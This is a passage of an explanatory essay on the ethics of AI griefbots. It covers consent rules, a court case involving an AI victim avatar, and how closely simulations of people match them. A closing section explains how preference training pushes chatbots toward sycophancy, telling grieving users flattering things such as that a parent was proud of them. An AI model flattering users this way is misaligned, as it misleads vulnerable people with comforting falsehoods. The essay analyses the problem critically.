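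But Daniel's copying differs from grave robbery because it leaves Irene's messages where they were. The griefbot also makes new statements, which a corpse can't do. If the messages are Irene's remains, the griefbot is something that Daniel and a software company made from them, like a face modelled in clay over a skull. Most of its fluency comes from other people's writing. The Spectator reports that Öhman, in a later book, maintains that digital remains do not merely represent the dead but *are* the dead. That may or may not be true of Irene's messages, but it can't be true of a sentence that a language model composed after her funeral.

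The analogy is weakest when there are hardly any remains. Barbeau made his simulation of Jessica Pereira from a paragraph he wrote and a few of her old messages. Stokes would treat an avatar of Elvis Presley made from public films and interviews differently from one made from a dead friend's Facebook posts, because the friend's profile was a form of self-presentation. By that test, Barbeau's paragraph is not part of Pereira's remains. But a griefbot made from a description could reveal a secret or slander someone as easily as one made from ten years of messages, so arguments from privacy and reputation apply to both.

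Irene's case is better compared to the misuse of an archive, because Daniel could have betrayed her just as thoroughly by forwarding her messages to his aunt. But suppose the griefbot had added, "By the end I was ready to go," and Irene had never said or felt anything like that. An archive could not have produced that false statement. Spitale and Germani make this distinction when they observe that someone might not mind relatives reading their diary but object to an AI using it to make new statements in their name. They also pass on a warning about digital "puppetry", in which users make the dead say things they would never have agreed to say. The nearest equivalent for a living person is a forged letter, which wrongs them in a different way from a leaked one.

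Some cases fall between an archive and a simulation. Elder (2023), in *Data After Death*, discusses a documentary about the chef and writer Anthony Bourdain in which a cloned voice reads passages he wrote. The film drew wide criticism, even though his estate had given permission and most viewers couldn't tell that the voice was artificial. The simulated performance implied that he had chosen to say those words aloud.

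### Remembering and replacing

Adam Buben, a philosopher at Leiden University, is concerned more with what users want from a griefbot than with what it reveals. He distinguishes recollection, which aims to "keep us aware of what has been taken from us", from replacement, which tries to cover the loss by filling the dead person's role with something else. He compares replacement to a widower who starts dating very soon after the funeral, which people find distasteful. The widower's need for company is real, but his haste suggests that he undervalued his wife. Buben also quotes Stokes's point that treating an AI avatar as able to replace a person implies that the person was interchangeable all along.

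One critic, Nora Freya Lindemann, found it implausible that anyone would mistake a griefbot for their mother. Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argued that users know they are engaging in make-believe with something that has no life of its own to share. Buben answers that replacement doesn't require this mistake, because a person can use the dead to fill a gap while knowing that they are dead. He cites the artist Laurie Anderson, who knows that her chatbot of Lou Reed isn't him but writes songs with it. Buben calls this a clear case of treating the dead as an instrument.

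If Anderson only needed a collaborator, any chatbot or living songwriter would do. She wants Reed's style, which is some evidence that she does not regard him as interchangeable. People also use the dead when they reread old letters for comfort, and hardly anyone condemns that. Buben allows that recollection and replacement can overlap, and that the acute need of a recently bereaved person might for a time outweigh the reasons against replacement. But his test depends on the user's attitude, so the same griefbot could be disrespectful when one sister uses it and innocent when another does.

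When Irene's sister asks the griefbot about the illness, she is at least trying to learn about Irene. Daniel might ask it every evening whether he was right to be angry with his boss, because his mother always used to take his side. Buben would find Daniel's questions more troubling, even though they reveal nothing and may harm no one.

### People who wanted a griefbot

Suppose instead that Irene had asked Daniel to build the griefbot and let the family hear everything, and he had promised to do so. An Epicurean would say that building it after her death does her no good, and that any comfort his promise gave her while she was dying was the whole benefit. Boonin accepts that people can benefit from events after their death, so on his view Daniel can still benefit his mother by keeping his promise.

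Daniel doesn't necessarily harm her if he never gets round to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar puzzle, in which a man who means to give away a winning lottery ticket dies before he hands it over. The intended recipient would have been far better off if the man had lived, but it is doubtful that his death harmed them. Failing to benefit someone often isn't a harm, though a promise would give Daniel a separate reason to act.

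Öhman and Floridi's framework permits a griefbot that Irene set up for herself, as long as it stays close to what she agreed to. That may be difficult, because they expect that the chatbot will probably be more sophisticated and more commercially calibrated within five years of a customer's death. Routine upgrades could therefore break the rule without anyone deciding to misrepresent her.

Buben thinks that even the dead person's permission may not be enough to make a simulation acceptable. He points out that I may still be to blame for punching someone in the face even if they let me. He imagines a university that uses a dead professor's recorded lectures to keep "her" teaching. If she had agreed, this might be a fine extension of her legacy, but the university could still be doing it to save money and avoid noticing that she is gone. What her consent would have to cover, and for how long,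 is a separate question.

### Would deleting a griefbot wrong anyone?

Stokes thinks there are moral reasons not to delete the profiles of the dead, and proposes that courts start from a presumption in favour of keeping them. One such reason comes from the philosopher Jeffrey Blustein, who wrote that memory can "rescue the dead from insignificance". As The Ethics Centre's *Online grief and the digital dead* explains, death ends a person's consciousness, but the living can preserve something of that person. Chan mentions African traditions in which the dead remain members of the community for as long as people remember them. For someone who believes this, erasing the last record of an ancestor could be much worse than a breach of privacy.

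Whether this protects griefbots depends on what would disappear with them. Stokes lists four factors for deciding whether to preserve a profile:

| Factor | Irene's griefbot |
|---|---|
| Does the content survive elsewhere? | Yes, Daniel has her messages |
| How vividly does it present her manner and personality? | Vividly, but partly in sentences she never wrote |
| Who could see it before her death, and what did she want? | Only Daniel saw the messages, and she wanted it to stay that way |
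| Will later additions bury what she left? | Yes, every conversation adds generated text |

Stokes included the last factor because condolence messages can push a dead person's own posts out of sight. A griefbot is an extreme case of this problem. Together, the factors favour keeping Irene's messages and give Daniel little reason to keep the griefbot. The result would be different if a provider held the only recordings of her telling stories about her childhood and deleted them along with her account.

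A person who wanted to be simulated has a stronger claim, but still a limited one. In Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's story, a dying father named Henry pays for twenty years of conversations between his griefbot and his daughter, who comes to find them draining. Switching the griefbot off would frustrate his desire and so, on Boonin's view, might harm him, but it wouldn't necessarily wrong him. A living father who wanted to message his daughter every day would have no right to her attention after she asked him to stop, and he wouldn't gain that right by dying.

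Deletion could wrong the griefbot itself only if it had interests of its own, and Buben leaves open whether some future system might. In a griefbot like Daniel's, however, deletion removes some instructions and a set of files. Other customers still use the language model that produced the replies, so even if the model had interests, it is not obvious that losing Irene's messages would affect them.

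Irene's sister is easier to wrong. If she has come to rely on the griefbot, Daniel should warn her before he removes it and let her save the conversations she wants to keep.

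## Whose consent does a griefbot need?

Jessica Pereira and Roman Mazurenko never agreed to a griefbot, and both died before they could have had much idea what one was. People don't agree on whose permission a griefbot needs, and there are at least four candidate rules. The first requires explicit permission from the person being simulated. The second allows a griefbot unless that person refused. The third leaves the decision to the family or estate. The fourth lets mourners use a griefbot without anyone's permission, as long as they use it privately.

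The rules lead to different results in this invented case. Hannah dies in a road accident at 29. She left no will and never mentioned griefbots. Her sister, Beth, has eight years of her messages. So does Craig, a former boyfriend whose number Hannah had blocked. Her parents, whom she hadn't spoken to for four years, have her older emails and are her next of kin. All of them want to build a griefbot of her.

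| Rule | Beth | The parents | Craig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit permission from Hannah | No | No | No |
| Permission unless Hannah refused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permission from the family or estate | Only if the parents agree | Yes | Only if the parents agree |
| No permission for private use | Yes, privately | Yes, privately | Yes, privately |

Spitale and Germani favour requiring explicit permission, which they compare to a will or an advance directive. The best argument for this is that a griefbot makes new statements in Hannah's name, and only she can authorise them. The requirement also protects her from Craig without anyone having to investigate why she blocked him. It works worst for people who never had the chance to answer. Beth could not have a griefbot of Hannah, although Hannah might well have agreed to one for her, and a child who dies at six could not have given meaningful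 permission.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want providers to encourage explicit consent, but they don't think a ban on griefbots without it is feasible, partly because providers would struggle to verify consent. They suggest that, while building the griefbot, the service should instead ask the data holder whether they ever talked with the dead person about how that person wanted to be remembered. This question might make Beth hesitate, but it wouldn't stop Craig.

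Presumed permission suits people who would not have minded a griefbot but never said so, and anyone who did mind could prevent one with a line in a will. The rule fails people who had good reason to object but could not have expected anyone to simulate them. Hannah blocked Craig's number, which is fairly strong evidence that she would have objected to him simulating her, but like most people of 29, she never put that in writing.

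Relatives can consider a specific proposal and change their minds if it turns out badly, which the dead can't do. They can also refuse permission to strangers. When fans made an AI avatar of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, his parents were outraged and said the video "exposed scars", according to Spitale and Germani. But relying on family permission assumes that the person trusted their family. In Hannah's case, it would let her parents simulate the daughter who had stopped speaking to them, and let them forbid Beth to do the same. Relatives are also often the ones who want the griefbot, so they would be giving themselves permission.

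The case for allowing private use without consent is that Beth can already reread Hannah's messages and imagine what she would say about a new job, and nobody thinks she needs permission for that. Stopping her from using a griefbot would also require someone to monitor how she grieves. Unfortunately, the argument applies equally to Craig. He could spend every evening with a simulation of a woman who had refused to speak to him, and never break the rule. Private griefbots also don't always stay private. In the earlier example of Irene, her son Daniel only had to share a link to tell the whole family about her cancer.

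Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska explain that OpenAI's 2023 usage policy required a chatbot that simulated another person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", with an exception for historical public figures. A label helps users who might otherwise misunderstand what they are talking to, but it doesn't help Hannah.

### Would people agree to it?

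In August 2023, 222 American adults answered an online survey about Catherine, a fictional woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends are considering a service that would recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures. When respondents imagined being Catherine, 28 per cent would have agreed to this, 59 per cent would not, and the rest were neutral. When they imagined being her parents, 17 per cent would have agreed.

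They also rated how acceptable it would be for the friends to go ahead, first without knowing Catherine's wishes, then assuming her parents agreed. Finally, a random half learned that Catherine herself had agreed, and the others learned that she had objected.

| What respondents knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her wishes were unknown | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Her parents had agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
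| She had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| She had objected | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Respondents considered her parents' permission a poor substitute for her own, and hardly any thought her friends could override her refusal. The other figures call for more caution because the sample was small and the question reminded people of "major concerns such as ethics and privacy" before they answered. A plan by friends to "revive" someone as an android also sounds more drastic than a sister's private text chat, which might have met with less resistance.

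The choice of default matters most for people without strong feelings about having a griefbot made of them after they die. If explicit permission is required, people will sign only if they like the idea enough to take the trouble of recording their wishes. If permission is presumed, they will refuse only if they dislike the idea enough to take the same trouble. Everyone else does nothing under either rule, so the default determines whether a griefbot of them is allowed.

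If few people record their wishes, a provider that treats silence as permission would be wrong about twice as often as right (59 per cent to 28 per cent, going by the survey). A defender of presumed permission could reply that a bereaved sister's need matters more than a dead person's mild dislike, but that reply depends on griefbots actually helping people like her.

Few people seem to record their wishes early. *Two in Three Japanese Adults Want “Digital Estate” Deleted After Death* reports a Rakuten Insight survey of adults aged 20 to 60, in which only 4 per cent were already preparing for the end of their lives. The finding in the title is about data, not simulation, but it also counts against treating silence as consent.

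TechRadar reports a commercial poll of 3,000 people by EduBrain in which one in three millennials and one in four members of Generation Z wanted AI to preserve them after death, compared with 10 per cent of Generation X. In the same poll, 27 per cent of Generation Z would want to immortalise their relatives. If these figures are even roughly right, many children will want griefbots of parents who would have refused.

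Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, interviewed 25 university graduates in Guangdong, China. Some thought that only the dead person's family should have access to a griefbot, while one said that "the decision should lie with the user, not others". Another wanted people to decide while they were still healthy, because many lose the ability to make decisions near the end of life. Interviews like these can't show how common each opinion is.

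The evidence is strongest on explicit refusals to be simulated, which should be final under any of the rules. Even a rule that freely allows private use needs this exception, though it would be hard to enforce against a mourner who runs the software at home.

### What a signature covers

Suppose Hannah had signed a form that read, "My family may use my messages and recordings to make an AI version of me." That wording would exclude Craig but leave much undecided.

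Hannah may have been thinking of her voice reading her old letters aloud, and she could have listened to a sample before she signed. But an avatar's answer, as Nowaczyk-Basińska explained to Scientific American, is a prediction of how the person would react in a particular context. Hannah could not have checked predictions about questions nobody had asked yet. A better form would separate the two, so that she could allow her voice and stories but no new opinions on, say, Beth's divorce.

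It also matters who uses the griefbot. When Hannah told Beth about her love life, she didn't mean for their parents to hear about it. In NYU's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine*, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the university's Center for Responsible AI, recommends making different versions of a griefbot for different users, so that information doesn't leak between them. She also warns that combining data from several sources can be very arbitrary, and that the same process might give an entirely different result the next day. So even if Hannah had tried a griefbot of herself and liked it, her family might receive one that she wouldn't have recognised.

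The technology will also change after the form is signed. Hannah might have had a text chat in mind when she signed, but twenty years later the form could still be in force and the provider might offer an agent that pays bills and joins family video calls. Her family could read "an AI version of me" as including the agent. A narrower reading is safer, because an agent could take irreversible actions in her name, while her family loses little if the griefbot only talks. The interview in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* would settle some of this in advance, but it can only cover powers that someone has already thought of.

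Hannah's permission also can't cover other people's secrets. Suppose her friend Priya once wrote to her about a miscarriage, and Beth wrote to her about debts. If their mother asks a griefbot that searches Hannah's messages how Beth is managing for money, the best match may be Beth's message about her debts. Deleting other people's messages wouldn't solve this, because Hannah's own replies ("I'm so sorry about the baby") also reveal the secrets.

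Asking everyone Hannah wrote to for consent is impractical. A simpler safeguard is to build each user's version only from messages that the user sent or received. Beth's griefbot could then tell her nothing from the archive that she hadn't already had a chance to read. It would also be a less complete likeness, since Hannah presumably showed Priya a different side of herself, which Beth might have liked to see.

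### Chen's alternative to individual consent

The rules so far all depend on identifying somebody with the right to decide. In *The Mediatization Attribute of ‘Griefbots’ and Its Relational Regulation* (2025), Chen Xiyi, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that this is the wrong approach. Chen criticises three existing proposals: settling who owns digital remains, relying on choices people made before death, and restricting the uses of the technology in advance. Chen considers them too individualistic and says they pay too little attention to relations between the living and the dead and among the living.

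Chen thinks a griefbot is justified by "maintaining connection", not by the dead person's interests or the mourner's emotional needs. This interest belongs to the relationship rather than to either person in it. Chen wants different arrangements for private mourning, for collective mourning in a shared space, and for mourning that one person has made public. Chen would also replace the individual's choice before death with consultation among several parties.

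This fits Hannah's case better than a next-of-kin rule. Beth had a relationship with Hannah to maintain, but Craig did not, because Hannah had ended theirs. Her parents' claim is doubtful for the same reason. Consultation would also let Priya say what worries her.

But somebody has to decide who takes part and what happens if they can't agree. If Beth wants a griefbot and her parents can't bear the idea, one side will have to give way. Hannah can't take part, and if she had written that she wanted no griefbot, a meeting of people who miss her could easily find reasons to overrule her. Some of the people Lu and colleagues interviewed in Guangdong asked for advance consent, so Chinese families may not all prefer consultation to individual choice.

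Consultation seems most useful when the dead person left no instructions, and how much agreement to require could depend on which of Chen's three settings the griefbot is used in. Beth could talk privately to a griefbot made from her own correspondence with Hannah. She would have to consult relatives and friends before sharing it with them, and she would need Hannah's own permission to publish it.

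### The consent of the living

In Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's story about a fictional service called Stay, a dying father, Henry, gives every permission a data donor can give and secretly signs a twenty-year contract for a griefbot. His adult children, Simon and Rebecca, never consented to it and can't switch it off. Rebecca wants to stop using it but feels guilty, because she knows her father wanted her and her children to use it. Guilt alone might keep a real person in her position talking to a griefbot for years.

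Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of mutual consent. A provider should obtain explicit consent from both the donor and the intended users before introducing those users to a griefbot. It should also send no notifications or reminders outside its own platform and let users leave at any time. In the University of Cambridge's account of the research, Nowaczyk-Basińska says a simulation may be a farewell gift to people who are not prepared to grieve in that way.

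It is hard to ask for this consent without causing some of the distress the principle is supposed to prevent. If Stay writes to Simon after the funeral to offer him a conversation with his father's griefbot, Simon learns something he might have preferred not to know. If Henry asks him beforehand, Simon can only decline by refusing his dying father. It would probably be best for Henry to mention the griefbot while he is alive and leave his children to contact the company if they ever want to, so that they can decline by doing nothing.

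Simon only needs the company's reminders to stop. Switching the griefbot off, as Rebecca wants, affects other people too, because Henry made it mainly so that his grandchildren could get to know him. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore distinguish between letting one user opt out and "retiring" the griefbot for everyone. They propose that providers retire a griefbot after a long period without use, or when the data holder who made it asks. Henry made this one, so nobody alive can make that request.

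Spitale and Germani would give the person's heirs or estate the authority to revise, pause or permanently retire the griefbot. Rebecca and Simon would then need each other's agreement, but not that of the company their father paid. They could also pause the griefbot and keep its files, so that the grandchildren could decide for themselves as adults.

### Speaking for the dead in public

Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in 2021. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people submitted written statements on Pelkey's behalf for the sentencing in Phoenix on 1 May 2025, and ten spoke. The court also heard an AI avatar of Pelkey forgive Horcasitas, using a script written by Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales. The avatar introduced itself as a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI", but also told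 the court that the video was "a true representation" of who he was, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

"Our goal was to make the judge cry," Wales says in PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). The judge said he loved the video and imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. If Pelkey was as forgiving as his sister believes, he might not have been pleased with the result.

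Wales agreed to the avatar and Pelkey could not, but Horcasitas was able to object and did. On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld his conviction but threw out the sentence. The court said the video "does not reflect actual events" and made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair" (Gault, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, 2026). The state and Pelkey's family had argued that the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from other videos at such hearings (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026).

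The court's concern was fairness to Horcasitas, so better evidence of Pelkey's consent would probably not have saved the sentence. Even if he had signed a form years earlier letting his sister speak for him in any court, the video would still have depicted him commenting on his own killing, which he never did. Spitale and Germani add that the experience of dying could have changed his outlook, and that no dataset could include that experience. That is true, but his sister would face the same problem in guessing what he would have said. A judge can treat her guess as a sister's opinion, whereas the avatar presented it as Pelkey's own.

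Wales told Gault that she will deliver the same script at the new sentencing, before the same judge, and is prepared to read it herself. If she does, everyone will be able to see that the words are hers.

Joaquin Oliver, a student, died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to Spitale and Germani, his parents created a griefbot of him as part of their campaign for gun control, and at first used it privately to hear his voice again. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in public. His parents agreed to all of this, but Joaquin had no chance to object. They may well be right about what he would have thought, and few people have a better claim to speak about his death, but they can argue for gun control in their own names. The griefbot makes it look as if Joaquin himself is taking part in the debate, which puts anyone who disagrees in the position of arguing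 with a dead student. Viewers also cannot tell which of its opinions he ever held.

A former boyfriend murdered Jennifer Crecente in 2006, when she was 18. In 2024 her father, Drew, came across a chatbot with her name and yearbook photograph on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for other people to talk to. Her family hadn't known about it, and nobody had asked for Drew's consent, so he could object only after it was public. The company then removed it.

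Presumed permission would have allowed Jennifer's chatbot, because in 2006 she could not have refused something that didn't exist. Requiring family permission would have allowed Oliver's griefbot and prevented Jennifer's. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would go further and keep griefbots out of public digital spaces such as social media, except those of historical public figures. That would have deprived the Olivers of a way to campaign, but it would have spared Drew Crecente from discovering Jennifer's chatbot.

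## How closely can a griefbot resemble the person?

People who agree to a griefbot of themselves presumably expect it to resemble them, but it can resemble them in one respect and not in others. Walter, an invented example, was a harbour pilot who died at 84. He belittled his daughter Joan throughout her childhood, but in old age he was patient and funny with her son, Tom. He left a few letters and eleven years of text messages, most of them to Tom.

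A griefbot of Walter could state true facts about him, such as the name of the first ship he brought into port, in prose he would never have used. It could copy his style, including the swearing and the missing full stops, but express opinions he would have hated. Or it could express his values, such as his contempt for people who didn't pay their debts, and still sound nothing like him. His manner also depended on the listener. He called Tom "skipper" and was sarcastic to Joan, so a griefbot that learned from his messages would probably talk to Joan the way he talked to Tom. If it left out his faults, it would be nicer than Walter was. Even a griefbot that closely resembled him at 80 would be unlike the 45-year-old Joan grew up with.

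A griefbot can have factual fidelity, meaning that what it says agrees with what the person did, believed or said, and felt likeness, meaning that its tone, wording and rhythm seem right to the user. A provider can check facts against the archive, but only Joan can judge, from memory, whether the griefbot talks to her as her father did.

### When there is no right answer

Tom is thinking of leaving the merchant navy to become a nurse, and he asks the griefbot what his grandfather Walter would have said. If Walter had warned three other relatives against giving up secure jobs, there is probably a true answer, and the griefbot might find it. But suppose his record is mixed, and he might have approved if Tom had explained the plan over a drink but disapproved if he had heard about it from Joan. Then even a complete archive and a perfect model couldn't determine what he would have said, because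 Tom's question leaves out the circumstances that would have decided it.

Questions about events since the person's death are harder still. Walter's opinion of a war that began after he died would have depended on what he read about it and whom he argued with, so answering for him means making up years of life he never had.

Even living people don't always give the same answer to the same question. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults took the same social survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches must be slips or misreadings, but on many subjects people probably have no settled opinion and form one when asked.

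Walter's character settles some questions about what he would have said, but not others. Anyone who knew him would know that he wouldn't have told Tom to rob the harbour office. On nursing, an honest reply would set out what Walter said about secure jobs and about the nurses who looked after him, and leave the conclusion to Tom. In third-person mode, it could add that Walter might have gone either way. In first-person mode, a simulated grandfather would sound absurd telling Tom that he might or might not be proud of him, so this mode favours a definite answer whether or not there is one.

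### What sixteen mourners noticed

Manning and colleagues studied how closely griefbots resemble the dead, as judged by people who knew them. The 16 participants were between 22 and 50 years old, and ten chose to talk to a simulated grandparent. Some of the deaths had happened less than a year earlier, and others more than twenty years earlier. Before the session, each participant filled in a short survey about the relationship and the dead person's personality and way of communicating.

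One researcher stayed on camera throughout each session. A second, the operator, introduced themselves, switched off their camera, and checked each of GPT-4's replies before passing it on. Participants spent about 20 minutes each with a first-person version and a third-person version. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds, which left time for perhaps a dozen exchanges with each version. The researchers varied the order because getting used to one version could affect how people judged the other. They then interviewed the participants about both.

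Most participants found the first-person version more vivid, and they judged both versions mainly by whether the language sounded right. One man's griefbot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. "Once it sounded off, I just couldn't get back into it," he said. Another griefbot called a woman "mija", as her grandmother would have, but also used Spanish endearments that her grandmother would not have used. The woman noticed this but carried on with the conversation. Another participant complained that the long replies read like email, without the quick exchanges she was used to.

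The third-person version introduced itself as speaking about the dead person, but several participants immediately began calling it "grandma" or "grandpa". One man told it he was unsure of his direction in life and asked what his grandfather would tell him. When the reply described what his grandfather would have said, he adjusted and answered, "That sounds like him." Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. Third-person wording therefore doesn't guarantee that users will keep their distance, though one woman preferred it because it felt less like an impersonation.

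Manning and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about emotional accuracy than factual accuracy. The evidence that they cared about emotional accuracy is stronger than the evidence that they cared less about facts. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so the griefbots had few opportunities to get known facts wrong. They also asked about things they had never known, so they couldn't have recognised errors in the answers. To find out whether facts matter, researchers would have to plant mistakes, such as the wrong home town, and see whether participants minded. The stepfather's greeting was arguably a factual mistake too, since it misrepresented how he spoke.

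The method also makes it easier for the chatbot to feel like the dead person. If a woman writes that her grandmother was warm and worried about everyone, and the model writes a warm, worried message, she will recognise her own description. One participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from. It could have come from the model's general training, and it would suit almost any caring older relative.

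Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) summed up the study's results as "positive", which fairly describes how most participants felt during one session of about an hour. But the researchers recruited through social media and personal referrals, and took only people willing to talk to an AI version of someone they had lost. An operator also checked every reply, and a fully automated griefbot might make more mistakes. The manuscript is inconsistent in places, variously describing the same participant as talking to her grandmother, her mother and her sister.

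### Testing copies of living people

The dead can't correct a griefbot's replies, so the best evidence about factual fidelity comes from "digital twins", language models that imitate a living person whose real answers are available for comparison.

Park and colleagues published the best-known test in 2024, under the title *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They built simulations from two-hour interviews, and these matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park compared this to a good friend predicting what someone would say. But 85 per cent was a ratio and not the share of answers that matched. A revised version of the study by Park and colleagues, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives the plain percentages:

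| Source of the answers | Matches with the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| AI with a short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| AI with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| AI with the two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| AI with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

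The best of these simulations would score about 92 per cent as a ratio, but giving everyone the most common answer would already score about 75 per cent.

The most worrying result for griefbots is that simulations based on a short paragraph were hardly better than giving everyone the same answer, even though participants had written the paragraphs about themselves. Project December also works from a paragraph, usually written by someone other than the person being simulated. Longer material did help, and simulations still matched 67.1 per cent of answers when a random four-fifths of the interview was removed. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries that removed people's own wording, accuracy fell only to 68.7 per cent. The model evidently predicted people's opinions from what they told the interviewer, and hardly at all from how they spoke. A griefbot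 could therefore sound very much like Walter without being any better at predicting his opinions.

The interviews didn't help the simulations predict behaviour. Participants also played games in which they divided real money or decided whether to trust another player. The simulations predicted their choices no better than guessing the average amount for everyone. Even after two hours of Walter talking about generosity, a model might fail to predict whether he would have lent Tom the deposit for a flat.

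Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got worse results. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared these digital twins with the real people in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic details, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The researchers also measured how well the twins predicted who would score higher than whom, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.20.

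The results probably differ mainly because the researchers asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues' survey covered subjects such as politics, religion and family, which people had often discussed in their interviews. The transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar matters, such as whether people would share a particular article or accept an algorithm making hiring decisions. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no real improvement.

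Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, tested twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey on questions from that survey. The best twins reached 78.8 per cent on the distance measure and a correlation of 0.59, which fits this explanation. They found that people's raw past answers worked better than a written summary of those answers. Even so, they call every twin "by design a lossy representation".

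Tom can therefore put some trust in the griefbot on subjects that Walter often discussed. On a new subject, its answer is likely to reflect how the model generally portrays an old harbour pilot.

In the test most like a griefbot made from messages, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each person would. The posts improved some predictions but not others. When GPT-4 answered the questions one at a time, its average error on openness to experience was 0.5 on a five-point scale. The error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The average looked good because the model tended to rate people as fairly open-minded, and many of them were. The models were old and the typical person had written fewer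 than 900 words, so a current model with a long private archive might do much better. But if a griefbot made an unusually closed-minded man sound open-minded, his family would notice the difference.

Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, found that simulations of office workers approximated the group's overall reactions to new products but failed to replicate the individual workers. That may be enough for a company testing a product, but a mourner wants a griefbot to resemble one particular person.

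These studies may overestimate how accurate griefbots are, because living people can give an interview designed to cover their lives, while a griefbot has to be built from whatever the dead person happened to write. On the other hand, survey questions may miss what a family recognises best, such as how someone talks to one particular relative, which none of these tests measured. In Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality?*, a journalist who met her own simulation thought such agents might capture only a narrow part of a personality.

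People who plan their own griefbots could run a test like this while they are alive. Walter could have answered a hundred questions that the provider kept out of the archive, then answered them again two weeks later. The provider could then give his family the griefbot's score, along with his own retest score and the score of a model that knew nothing about him.

### Why the copy tends to be nicer

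When the archive doesn't show how the person would reply, the model relies on its training, and developers train most chatbots to be pleasant assistants. They start with a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Usually, people then compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences as a score, or reward. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce replies with higher rewards while keeping it fairly close to the base model.

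Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this can make a chatbot agree with users who are wrong. In the idealised case, training changes the probability of each reply y to a message x as follows:

P_trained(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

Here r is the reward and β is how strongly training favours it. Suppose Joan asks, "You were proud of me really, weren't you?" and the base model would make Walter say yes 40 per cent of the time. If the reward, which reflects people's preferences, is one point higher for "yes" than for "no", training raises that to 64 per cent when β is 1 and 83 per cent when β is 2, without adding any information about Walter.

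The size of the change depends on how strongly the base model favoured one answer. If Walter's letters had made the base model only 2 per cent likely to say yes, the same training with β at 1 would raise that to about 5 per cent. A griefbot is therefore most likely to tell users what they want to hear when there is little evidence about the dead person, and users can't check its answers in those cases.

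Whether agreement earns a higher reward depends on the preferences that developers collect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't teach flattery in every situation, but flattery seems likely when a grieving daughter asks whether her father was proud of her.

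Simulated people seem to be too nice. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models act out group chats, which were more positive and repetitive than real conversations. They found a similar preference for positive replies in datasets that developers use for training, which may explain the positivity. Peng and colleagues' twins were more likely than the people they copied to answer that others are fair and can be trusted. They also matched those people less well on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than another.

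*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on records of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. Assistant models predicted human responses less well than the base models they came from did. The difference was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Adding details such as a participant's age, nationality and questionnaire answers made almost no difference to predictions about that individual.

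Other kinds of training can reverse some of this. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training models on real human replies made their answers harder to tell from people's, and that prompting had a smaller or less consistent effect. Fine-tuning on Walter's messages might therefore restore more of his bluntness than telling the model to be blunt would. But most of those messages were to Tom, so fine-tuning on them would probably not restore the way he treated Joan.

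### Should a cruel parent's griefbot be cruel?

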